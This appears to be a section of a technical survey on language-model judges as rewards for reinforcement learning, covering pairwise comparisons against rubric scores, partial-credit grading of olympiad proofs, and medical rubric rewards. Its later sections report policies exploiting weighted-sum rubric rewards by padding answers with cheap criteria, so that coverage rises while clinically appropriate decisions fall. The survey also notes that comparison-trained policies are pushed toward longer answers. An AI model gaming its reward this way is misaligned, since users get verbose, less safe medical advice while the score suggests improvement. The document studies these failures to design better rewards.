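The case for win rates assumes that judges find it easier to compare responses than to score them. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a reply to a court motion. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels of quality, using prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. The lawyers alternated between scoring three answers to one task with a rubric written by legal experts and comparing three answers to the next task in pairs. No lawyer judged the same task both ways.

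| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements that favoured the better answer (ties count half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average Spearman correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The two correlations exaggerate the difference between the methods. Each covers only three levels of quality, and pooling judgments can produce a nearly perfect order even when each judgment is only modestly reliable. The study has about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each comparison independently has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. A single lawyer's comparison is therefore much less reliable than a reader might infer from the correlation of 0.908, although it is still more reliable than a pair of rubric scores.

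Length explains much of the remaining advantage. The better answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so a lawyer could have picked it almost every time by length alone. To test the effect of length, the researchers replaced the weaker answer in some pairs with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these pairs and preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

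If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the whole fall is due to length. Half came from the excellent answer losing the benefit of being longer, and half from the penalty for being shorter. The benefit was therefore 13.3 points, about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. Without it, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent answer 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores, though the two figures come from different samples. The researchers point out that length isn't necessarily a bias here, because a thorough legal analysis often needs more words. A policy trained on such comparisons would still have an incentive to write longer answers, whether or not the extra words were useful.

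The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to these differences in quality. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Most of the criteria they sampled concerned completeness, so an excellent answer and an intermediate one that covered the same points would earn the same marks. A rubric with more criteria on the quality of reasoning might have distinguished these answers better.

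Eight language models also recovered the intended order better when comparing answers than when scoring them with the rubric. GPT-5.4 favoured the better answer in 59.9% of comparisons but gave it the higher rubric score only 42.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its deductions for faults caused much of this. On average, it awarded 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points to intermediate, good and excellent answers, then deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0. This left totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, with the excellent answers last. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4's average scores placed excellent above intermediate on 83% of the tasks, up from 37%. Part of the apparent weakness of absolute scoring therefore came from how the rubric added up points. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' own scores.

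The time saved also depends on the number of answers. Three answers form three pairs, so comparing was much faster than scoring. At the same speeds, comparing all 28 pairs of eight answers would take 54 minutes, while scoring them would take 38.

### Uses that need more than an order

Developers often add a judge's score to other rewards, and then the score's scale matters again. Suppose experts would give two responses rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and the better one gets a 0.3 penalty for being too long. It still wins, by 0.6 to 0.5. But if a judge compresses the scale and gives them 0.8 and 0.6, the better response loses after the penalty, by 0.5 to 0.6.

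Order-only rewards don't solve this problem. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) has a judge pick winners among long answers over several rounds, rescales the results so that the worst answer gets 0 and the best almost 1, and adds 1 for correct formatting. The worst answer with correct formatting therefore scores about the same as the best answer without it, no matter how much their content differs.

An order also leaves out how much better one response is than another. Suppose experts give five responses 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 9. Normalising those scores gives the first four responses advantages between −0.56 and −0.44 and the last an advantage of +2.00. Normalising win rates instead gives the response scored 3.3 an advantage of +0.71, although it is barely better than the worst. *HumorGen* (2026), which trained models to write jokes, initially kept its numerical ratings for this reason rather than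 converting them to ranks. Whether the gaps in a judge's scores help or mislead the policy depends on how closely they match the gaps in experts' scores.

Choosing training prompts can also require more than the order of responses. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes DAPO, a method that discards prompts on which all the responses earn the same reward. If the rewards are win rates, those of eight consistently ranked responses always have a standard deviation of 0.33, so this filter can't distinguish a prompt with very different responses from one with trivial differences. Developers who want to drop prompts that are too easy or too hard need absolute scores, and an offset in those scores would make them drop the wrong prompts.

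Within-group win rates can't show whether the policy is improving either. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward is one half on every prompt throughout training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that no change in the policy can raise this average. The policy still learns, because GRPO credits each response with its own wins and doesn't count the losses those wins cause for other responses. But developers can't use the average to find the prompts on which the policy does badly or to decide when to stop training.

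A rising average of absolute scores during training may not mean that the responses are improving. In the fiction experiments, the average absolute reward rose almost to its maximum, but the share of stories that GPT-5.2 preferred to the original model's did not consistently increase. Developers therefore need an outside check, such as regular comparisons with the original model's responses, whether the reward uses absolute scores or only the order of responses.

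### When every response is bad

A comparison always has a winner, even if both responses are dangerous. If all eight answers to a medical question recommend a harmful dose, one of them can still win every comparison, and training will make the model more likely to give that answer.

*CoRPO* (2025) raises the same objection to GRPO with graded scores. Suppose a negative reward means failure, and four failed responses receive −0.9, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.3. Their mean is −0.7, so GRPO gives the last one a positive advantage. *CoRPO* argues that a failed response should never get a positive advantage. Supporters of partial credit would answer that rewarding the least bad response helps a weak policy to improve. But doing so may make a wrong answer more likely and make good answers that the policy could have written, but didn't, less likely.

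Switching from comparisons to scores would not remove this problem, because group normalisation discards the level of the scores. Developers would have to measure rewards against a fixed reference, which lets the policy learn even from a group in which every answer is wrong. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) shows that this can help when rewards only mark answers as right or wrong. With four responses to each question, 69% of the logged groups gave no signal because all their rewards were equal. On school mathematics problems, the paper's version with a fixed reference reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for Dr. GRPO. With eight responses, the gap narrowed to 85.8% against 81.7%.

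In mathematics, an answer key sets the standard for a correct answer. On open-ended tasks, the judge would have to set the standard itself, so how severely it grades would matter again, as it did when Sunkavalli's judges applied a fixed pass mark to essays.

A single preference also doesn't show why a response lost. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that it merges all the criteria into one verdict, while separate marks show which criteria a response fails. Developers can derive a preference by adding up those marks, but they can't recover the marks from a preference. However, the derived preference may be less accurate, as it was in the law study.

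Motwani and colleagues compare responses on one criterion at a time, which recovers part of this information. They calculate that when a judge finds two responses about equally good, an overall comparison on $K$ equally weighted criteria gives $1/K^2$ as much information about a given criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone, or 1/169 with 13 criteria. Separate comparisons show which response has the better plot or the safer advice, but not whether either is good enough. Developers can add a yes/no check for requirements a response must meet, such as a safe dose, and use comparisons for everything else.

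## Whether judges can award partial credit as experts do: mathematical proofs

Unlike a judge that only compares responses, a judge that awards partial credit has to decide how good each response is. Olympiad proofs are a good test because contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) already mark proofs from 0 to 7 and give points for partial progress.

One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a nonreal root. A 7-point marking scheme for it gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position. Deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row earns 2 more, and proving that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots earns the last 2. A proof that stops after the second step scores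 3, and a complete proof with one small gap scores 6.

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, collected expert scores for 435 proofs of 145 problems from six competitions. o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking schemes from reference solutions, and the experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. The experts treated each scheme as a guide and could give full credit to a valid proof that took another route. They double-marked 41% of the proofs and came within a point of each other on 87.5% of those, then settled disagreements by discussion. They could also look at a language model's assessment before scoring, which may have pulled their scores towards the model's.

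### What the marking scheme changes

Six models then scored the proofs as judges. They always saw the problem and the proof, and in some conditions they also saw a reference solution, the marking scheme, or both. The table gives each judge's offset in points.

| Judge | Neither | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
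| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, every judge scored the proofs too generously. A reference solution alone removed no more than half of the excess, and the marking scheme had a much larger effect. A reference solution shows how to prove the result, but not how many points each part is worth, such as 3 points for the first two steps. Much of the over-scoring therefore seems to come from leaving the point values out of the prompt. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of giving judges the point values from the effect of showing them how the proof works, because a marking scheme also outlines the proof.

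With both documents, o3's mean absolute error fell from 1.68 to 0.96 points, and the share of its scores within a point of the experts' rose from 49.5% to 76.5%. Its ranking of the three proofs for each problem improved less, with Kendall's tau rising from 0.44 to 0.50.

Leaving out the material also compressed o3's scores. Without it, o3 scored proofs worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points higher than it did with both documents, and proofs worth 5 to 7 points an average of 0.8 points lower, which narrowed the gap between weak and strong proofs by 2.5 points. Ma and colleagues describe the 1.7 points as over-scoring, but they appear to be comparing o3's scores with those it gave when it had both documents, so its error relative to the experts could be somewhat different.

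In one case, o3 judged a proof essentially correct and gave it 7 when grading without the documents. With them, it found that a key inequality failed and gave the proof 1. In 16 of the 20 largest disagreements of this kind, the proof had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error.

ProofGrader, the judge that Ma and colleagues recommend, runs o3 five times with both documents and takes the median as the final score. Its mean absolute error is 0.93, compared with 0.98 for an average single run, and 77.7% of its scores are within a point of the experts'.

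This accuracy depends partly on the judge using the same scheme as the experts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new scheme from the same instructions, the mean absolute error of a single o3 run rose from 0.96 to 1.16. The offset rose only to +0.22, well below the +0.92 that o3 had with neither document. A reasonable scheme seems enough to remove most of the general leniency, but matching the experts on individual proofs also requires dividing the points as they did.

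### Sound proofs with low marks

ProofGrader's average offset is almost zero because its errors nearly balance. It scored 10.8% of the proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. Some of the low scores were far too low, and Ma and colleagues read examples to find out why.

In a proof for a 2023 USAMO problem, o3 used a valid coordinate method but mislabelled a point. ProofGrader treated every later statement about angles and lines as unjustified, although a human grader would have given most of the credit. DeepSeek-R1 began another proof with wrong equations, then started again and solved the problem correctly. The experts marked only the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt and scored the proof close to zero. In a third proof, ProofGrader penalised the same mistake twice by withholding the points for the steps it affected and then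 deducting more for a major error.

In training, these errors would give a policy that corrects its own mistake mid-proof a lower reward than one that never shows the mistake, even if both end with the same valid argument. An overall correction of the judge's scores couldn't fix this, because the judge over-scores other proofs by similar amounts. The over-scored proofs tend to look complete, with the expected lemmas in the expected order, but depend on a false claim.

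### Generous marks for unfinished proofs

In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) studied how a judge's errors vary with the true grade. They used 90 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro to problems shortlisted for the IMO, which human graders had scored on four levels. They also used 385 human-graded solutions by 12 models to IMO and USAMO 2025 problems from MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, and dropped most of those graded zero to balance the grades. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was given the problem, the solution and a short definition of each score from 0 to 7, such as "minor progress" for 2.

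On both sets, the judge over-scored solutions with low and middle grades. When the human grade was between 0 and 3, most of the wrong scores were a few points too high. The judge's scores were closer to the human grades for solutions worth 5 or more. It would have done well if it had only had to decide whether a solution deserved at least 5.

The judge's scores on the MathArena solutions look reasonable by one overall measure and poor by another. Their Pearson correlation with the human grades was 0.67, but their mean absolute error was 2.32 points, compared with 1.87 if every solution had been given the average grade. If the judge's scores varied as much as the human grades did, its root-mean-square error of 2.75 would imply that its scores were about 1.9 points too high on average. Subtracting 1.9 points from every score would help on average, but it would make the scores of good solutions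 too low, because those were not inflated by that much.

Mahdavi and colleagues suggest why partial credit is harder to award than a verdict on the whole proof. A judge only has to find a gap to reject an incomplete proof, but to decide whether it deserves 2 points or 4, the judge has to know how much work the proof's approach still requires. Being able to solve the problem another way may not help with this.

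The results for o3 fit this explanation. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 scored proofs 1.4 points higher than it did with them on problems it couldn't solve, and 0.9 points lower on problems it could. But most proofs of the problems it couldn't solve were probably weak, so this may be the same pattern that appeared when Ma and colleagues grouped the proofs by quality.

RefGrader tries to supply the missing route in five steps:

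1. The model groups many correct solutions to the problem by approach.
2. It finds the group closest to the solution it has to mark.
3. It breaks a reference solution from that group into main steps.
4. It divides 7 points among those steps.
5. It looks for errors and for contradictions with the reference, then awards the points.

The first two steps address a weakness of marking schemes that a model writes from one official solution. Annotators in the ProofGrader project complained that such schemes gave points for following the steps of that solution. For one problem, the human-written scheme instead gave points for how strong a bound the contestant had proved, regardless of method.

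Mahdavi and colleagues report that their procedure agreed with human grades better than a single prompt did, on both sets of solutions and across several measures. The extra information may explain more of the gain than the extra steps. Ma and colleagues had models list a proof's errors before scoring it, while keeping the reference and scheme the same. This raised o3's mean absolute error from 0.96 to 1.07 but lowered o4-mini's from 1.37 to 1.25.

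### Newer judges and planted errors

These judges date from 2025 or earlier. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models, including some from 2026, on 48 solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. The researchers made the solutions by planting errors in correct proofs that should lower the score by a chosen number of points. The most common error was a logical gap, followed by a misapplied theorem.

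The table compares two human experts with six of the judges, which had both the reference solution and the marking scheme. The figures for the judges are averages over repeated single runs.

| Grader | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Mean absolute error | Exact agreement | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, compared with each other | 0.76 | 0.62 | 58% | ±0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 0.63 | 1.38 | 38% | −0.62 |
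| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.61 | 1.36 | 41% | +0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 1.51 | 29% | +0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.47 | 1.62 | 36% | +1.37 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 2.23 | 25% | +1.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 3.10 | 17% | +3.06 |

Even the best judges' errors were more than twice as large as the difference between the experts. The comparison uses 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between judges mean little, but the gap between judges and experts is large on every measure. The judges tested include no OpenAI model newer than GPT-5, so the strongest current judges may come closer to the experts.

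GPT-5 had both documents each time, but its mean absolute error was 1.06 on the proofs that Ma and colleagues collected and 1.51 on the proofs with planted errors. Planted errors may be harder to mark because the rest of the proof is a correct solution. One broken step can lead to deductions at several later steps, and a judge that checks off each item in the scheme could miss those deductions.

The errors also changed direction. Ospanov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each with and without extended reasoning. All six versions scored the proofs too low, by 0.42 to 2.83 points, when they lacked the reference solution and marking scheme, and five of the six scored too high when they had them. The pattern was reversed for naturally flawed proofs, which judges scored most generously without the documents. A judge that finds a planted flaw may fail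 the whole proof if it has no scheme, but might credit the intact parts if it has one. Whatever the cause, an offset measured on one kind of flawed proof does not reliably predict the offset on another.

To improve the scores, Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each argument was. Their method, MABGrader, uses most of its 16 rounds on the grades that look most promising. Compared with a majority vote over 16 runs of ProofGrader's prompt, MABGrader raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 and cut its offset from +1.33 to +0.34. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's kappa stayed at 0.66, the highest any of the four models reached with MABGrader.

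All these measures pool the grades, so they don't show how well a judge distinguishes a 2 from a 4. Ma and colleagues' second set of proofs provides indirect evidence. Two small models wrote these proofs, and about 70% of them were worth 0. ProofGrader's mean absolute error was only 0.43 on this set, less than half its error on the main set, which suggests that worthless proofs are much easier to mark than partly successful ones. But a judge that gave every proof a 0 would have had an error of about 0.85. Without the documents, o3 did worse, with an error of 1.76.

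MathArena's developers used a jury of language models to mark solutions to the USAMO 2026 problems, then checked all the solutions by hand (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). They were concerned that biases such as a model's preference for its own work would distort comparisons between models. The published scores therefore don't measure how well the jury marks on its own.

### Strict and liberal instructions

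If unstated conventions cause some of the errors, telling the judge how generous to be should reduce them. Sapkota and Murshed (2026) tried this on a university discrete mathematics exam in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*. Six configurations of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude marked 28 students' answers to seven open-ended questions. One prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, and the other told the judge to credit valid ideas even if the notation or wording was imperfect.

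The liberal prompt lowered the average error per question for all six configurations, from a range of 2.22–2.52 points to 1.87–2.11. It also lowered the error in the students' total scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total-score error fell from 12.66 to 8.00 points, the lowest of the six.

ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking was consistently severe, especially with the strict prompt. With that prompt, its errors averaged 2.29 points per question, or 16.03 points over the seven questions, and its average error in the total score was 15.96. Errors in opposite directions would have partly cancelled in the total, so nearly every student's errors must have been in the same direction. With the liberal prompt, the errors averaged 13.09 points over the seven questions and the average error in the total was 11.25, so most of each student's errors were still in the same direction.

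Sapkota and Murshed added the liberal prompt after noticing that early marks looked too harsh, then tested it on the same exam, so the improvement is a best case. A more generous prompt would reduce a strict judge's error even if it raised scores indiscriminately. The correlation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34 under the liberal prompt. This gives no evidence that the model got better at identifying partial understanding, although with 28 students the drop could be due to chance.

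A strict instruction had a similar effect on judges that were too generous with olympiad proofs. When Ma and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to follow the marking scheme literally, its mean absolute error fell from 1.34 to 1.23, but its Kendall's tau also fell, from 0.53 to 0.48. With group normalisation, a change like this could make the reward worse, so developers who adjust a judge's severity should also check how well it ranks proofs.

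### What a coarse scale loses

Judges do much better when they only have to decide whether a proof is correct. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by language models that 13 former olympiad contestants labelled as correct or incorrect. Two human graders agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both marked. If their errors are independent, each is wrong about 5% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy was 90.8%, about the same as a human grader's. A judge that called every proof incorrect would be right on about 57% of the full collection.

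This doesn't mean that correct/incorrect labels make a better reward. As with the two-level and three-level marks in ResearchRubrics, merging grades removes disagreements without improving the judge. It also gives the same label to a nearly finished proof and one that makes no progress.

That loss is greatest for a policy that seldom completes a proof. Qwen3-4B, one of the two small models in the second set of proofs, averaged 0.92 points out of 7. It scored 0 on 70% of its proofs and averaged about 3 points on the rest. Even if all its points had come from perfect proofs, only 13% of its proofs would have been perfect. If only complete proofs were rewarded, and responses to the same problem succeeded independently, at least about a third of groups of eight responses would contain no success and provide no training signal. The true share of such groups must be higher, because some of the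 points were for partial progress.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which describes a model trained to write and check proofs, uses a scale between these two. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scores 0. Suppose a policy writes four proofs that olympiad graders would score 0, 1, 3 and 6. With correct/incorrect labels, all four get the same reward. The three-level scale would probably give the last one 0.5 and the others 0, so the proof graded 3 would score the same as a blank page even though it gets halfway through the argument. A policy whose proofs rarely get more than 3 from graders would hardly ever receive 0.5.

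The same limit applies when a judge selects the best of several attempts. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and human experts scored all of them. Always choosing the best proof would have given an average score of 4.62. ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14, compared with 2.48 for a version of o3 that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect. When such a judge rejects all 16 proofs, or accepts several, it has no basis for choosing among them.

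The scale may not explain all of the difference. ProofGrader also uses a marking scheme and five runs, and o3's scores from 0 to 7 led to much worse choices without a scheme than with one. ProofGrader also chose better proofs than two methods that had o3 compare proofs in pairs. These results are evidence that graded scores from a well-informed judge can tell unfinished proofs apart, although Ma and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores.

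Intermediate grades matter less when the model writing the proofs is strong enough. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 earned 98% of the available points on USAMO 2026. Nearly all its proofs must have been complete or almost complete, so intermediate grades could have reflected only small flaws.

### How to test the middle grades

A judge can agree closely with experts overall even if its middle grades carry no information. Suppose experts give 40% of a set of proofs a 0 and 20% a 7, and spread the remaining 40% evenly over grades 1 to 6. Suppose also that a judge matches the experts on every 0 and every 7 but gives all the other proofs a 3. Its mean absolute error is 0.60, it comes within a point of the experts on 80% of the proofs, and its quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.91. All three figures look excellent, even though the judge gives the same grade to a proof that has barely begun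 and one that is missing only a single detail.

A proper test would therefore use only proofs that experts score from 1 to 6. The judge's scores should predict the experts' scores on these proofs better than a constant does, and should put proofs of the same problem in the right order. A second expert should mark the same proofs to show how much agreement is possible. The experts should mark the proofs without seeing a model's assessment, and at least some of the judging should use a marking scheme that the experts didn't use.

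ProofGrader's results partly meet this standard. Its Kendall's tau of 0.54 measures how well it ranks proofs of the same problem, and if there were no ties, it would mean that about 77% of pairs are in the right order. But some of these pairs consist of a complete proof and a worthless one, which are easier to order. The proofs also came from three different models, and responses from a single policy are likely to be more alike.

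Some medical criteria resemble steps in a proof. An answer that recommends the right dose of bicarbonate without explaining why is like a proof with a correct but unjustified step, and a rubric can state how much credit it earns. The benefit of a marking scheme should therefore carry over to medical criteria, at least in part. The warning about schemes that the experts didn't use should also apply, because developers often train on rubrics that a language model wrote and no physician has used for marking.

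The points in a proof's marking scheme lead towards a complete argument, and mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is complete. Both features are less common in other fields. A medical answer, for example, can earn most of its points and still contain a dangerous recommendation. Olympiad schemes cap the score for comparable errors, for example at 5 points if a key lemma is flawed, and medical rubrics could do the same for unsafe advice. Legal work differs from proofs even more. When practising lawyers scored answers with a rubric, they favoured the better one only slightly more often than chance, so it is unclear whether there is a stable expert grade for a judge to match.

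## Which kind of reward trains a better model

A judge that scores responses much as experts do can still produce a bad policy. Training moves the policy towards whatever earns a high score, so a small error that the policy can exploit may do more harm than a large random one. To compare kinds of reward, researchers need to train copies of the same model on each one and assess the trained models with something other than the reward.

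### Holistic scores against weighted sums

Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on several kinds of reward. The table shows the medical policies' scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. For the policies trained on science questions, it shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.2% | 30.3% |
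| Score from 1 to 10, no rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Score from 1 to 10, reference answer in view | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Yes/no sum, four generic criteria | 24.7% | 34.9% |
| Yes/no sum, rubrics by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Yes/no sum, rubrics by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Score from 1 to 10, o3-mini's rubric in view | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Score from 1 to 10, GPT-4o's rubric in view | 31.9% | 36.6% |

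On HealthBench, models trained on a holistic score from a judge that saw the rubric scored higher than models trained on the sum of yes/no verdicts, by 2.1 points with GPT-4o's rubrics and 5.5 points with o3-mini's. HealthBench itself adds up yes/no verdicts, so any bias in the test should have favoured the sum.

The results support giving the judge a rubric. They don't support preferring sums of yes/no verdicts to graded scores, because the best reward on each test was a score from 1 to 10. They also don't show that ten levels work better than two, because the holistic judge weighs the criteria itself, whereas the sum applies fixed weights to separate verdicts. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

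In other runs, Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench prompts outside the test set. Using only a judge's score from 1 to 10 as the reward gave 23.9%, showing the judge a reference answer gave 31.7%, and having it give an overall score based on a rubric gave 35.9%. The rubric's source mattered about as much as the reward's format. The 35.9% fell to 32.4% when o3-mini wrote the rubrics without seeing reference answers.

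GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit its mistakes would have scored higher on HealthBench too. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has an answer key, and the holistic score led there too, by 5.3 and 6.3 points. But GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

The benefit of a rubric also varied between judges. Gunjal and colleagues repeated the training with four judges, comparing holistic scores given with and without a rubric. The rubric added 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, 0.8 with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 0.1 with the 14-billion version and 4.7 with the 7-billion version. The gains don't follow judge size, which suggests differences of two or three points between single training runs could be due to chance.

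### How cheap criteria make up for a missed decision

A weighted sum lets a response make up for any missed criterion by meeting others. In one training prompt from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 yes/no criteria with a total weight of 233. Listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 points, stating that the pain followed the accident is worth 8, and describing whiplash as a common injury is worth 7. A response that meets the last two criteria but omits the warning signs therefore scores 5 points more than one that lists the warning signs but misses the other two.

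Suppose the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$. If $W$ is the total weight, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{1}{W}\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Raising any $p_i$ by one percentage point adds $0.01\,w_i/W$ to the reward, however hard the criterion is to meet. Recognising an emergency takes clinical judgement that a small model may lack, but almost any model can add a sentence about whiplash. Adding such sentences is therefore the quickest way to raise the reward.

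Before any training, the researchers tested this incentive by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, while a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed it by 1.1 points.

They then trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical prompts, with Doubao-mini as the judge. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the results on two measures. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, which uses criteria specific to each prompt, as the training rubrics did. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria measure whether a response gets the main decisions right for the user.

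Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The responses became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", a trained policy answered with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that prompt, one of which was to give an emergency referral that isn't too wordy or indirect.

Physicians wrote the criteria, but they did not score the responses. On a set of examples that physicians had also judged, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (a balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65). Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but by 19.3 when scored by GPT-5.6 Luna and 8.2 when scored by Doubao-lite, which comes from the same family as the training judge. Because all three judges gave a decline but the amounts varied widely, the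 direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

Length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Tripling the weight of the most critical criteria and removing credit for formatting and duplicates left it at 25.3. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model raised it to 49.3, but coverage fell back to 28.4, so the policy had kept little of what it learned.

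### Combining the same criteria differently

If the sum causes the problem, the researchers should be able to reduce it without changing what the criteria require. They tried three alternatives:

- Verbatim grouping sorts the original criteria into a few groups, and a response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in it.
- Holistic scoring shows the judge the original checklist and asks for one score from 1 to 10.
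- ProRubric uses the same groups but rewrites each as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the response earns nothing for that group. The judge gives one yes/no verdict per group.

They also trained a version of ProRubric in which the judge scores each group from 0 to 3. The table shows averages over three training runs, with standard deviations for appropriateness.

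| Reward | Levels per mark | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 2 | 32.1 | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 11,700 |
| Verbatim grouping | 2 | 33.8 | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 10,400 |
| Holistic score | 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 2 | 35.0 | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, four levels | 4 | 35.1 | 36.3 ± 1.8 | 11,500 |

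All four alternatives beat the weighted sum on both measures. Verbatim grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the wording of any criterion. Holistic scoring recovered 38%. Its 2.8-point lead in coverage is similar to those Gunjal and colleagues found on HealthBench with a different policy and judge.

Grouping works by changing which criteria are worth improving. If a response meets the criteria in group $k$ independently, and the group has weight $W_k$, the gain from raising $p_i$ is

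$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j\in k,\;j\neq i}p_j$$

Suppose a group has three criteria, which the policy meets with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The product of the other two probabilities is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the hard criterion and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for each easy one, so the same increase in probability is worth 4.5 times as much on the hard criterion. In a plain sum with equal weights, it would be worth the same on all three.

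The same formula shows the drawback of grouping. If the policy meets each of the three criteria only 10% of the time, the product of the rates for the other two is 0.01, so improving on any one criterion barely raises the expected reward. When the researchers merged each rubric into a single yes/no description, about two-thirds of the groups of eight responses had identical rewards and so gave no training signal. Appropriateness was still 36.9, but coverage dropped to 33.5.

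A larger policy, Qwen3-8B, gave similar results. Its appropriateness score fell from 62.5 before training to 29.5 with the weighted sum, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with holistic scoring. At both sizes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated appropriateness lower after training with any of these rewards than before. ProRubric still adds up the groups, so a policy can make up for failing one group by earning points in another.

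Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers instead of giving it rewards, did better on both measures. The training data was a published set of answers, each the best of six by rubric score. With Qwen3-4B, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and the HealthBench score was 35.1, about the same as ProRubric's. Accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam with an answer key, fell by 5.7 points, while it barely changed with ProRubric.

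The weighted sum was less harmful outside medicine. On a set of four general criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points for the medical policies, 11.2 for science and 7.1 for dialogue, but rose by 16.0 for creative and professional writing. In science, holistic scoring and verbatim grouping recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. The weighted sum did slightly better than ProRubric on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions that rewards broad coverage.

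### What the four-level scores add

Appropriateness was 36.3 with four-level credit and 36.8 with ProRubric, the yes/no version it should be compared with. The weighted sum scored 26.0, but its gap from the four-level version is not evidence for intermediate grades, because the four-level version also uses ProRubric's groups, rewritten descriptions and failure clauses.

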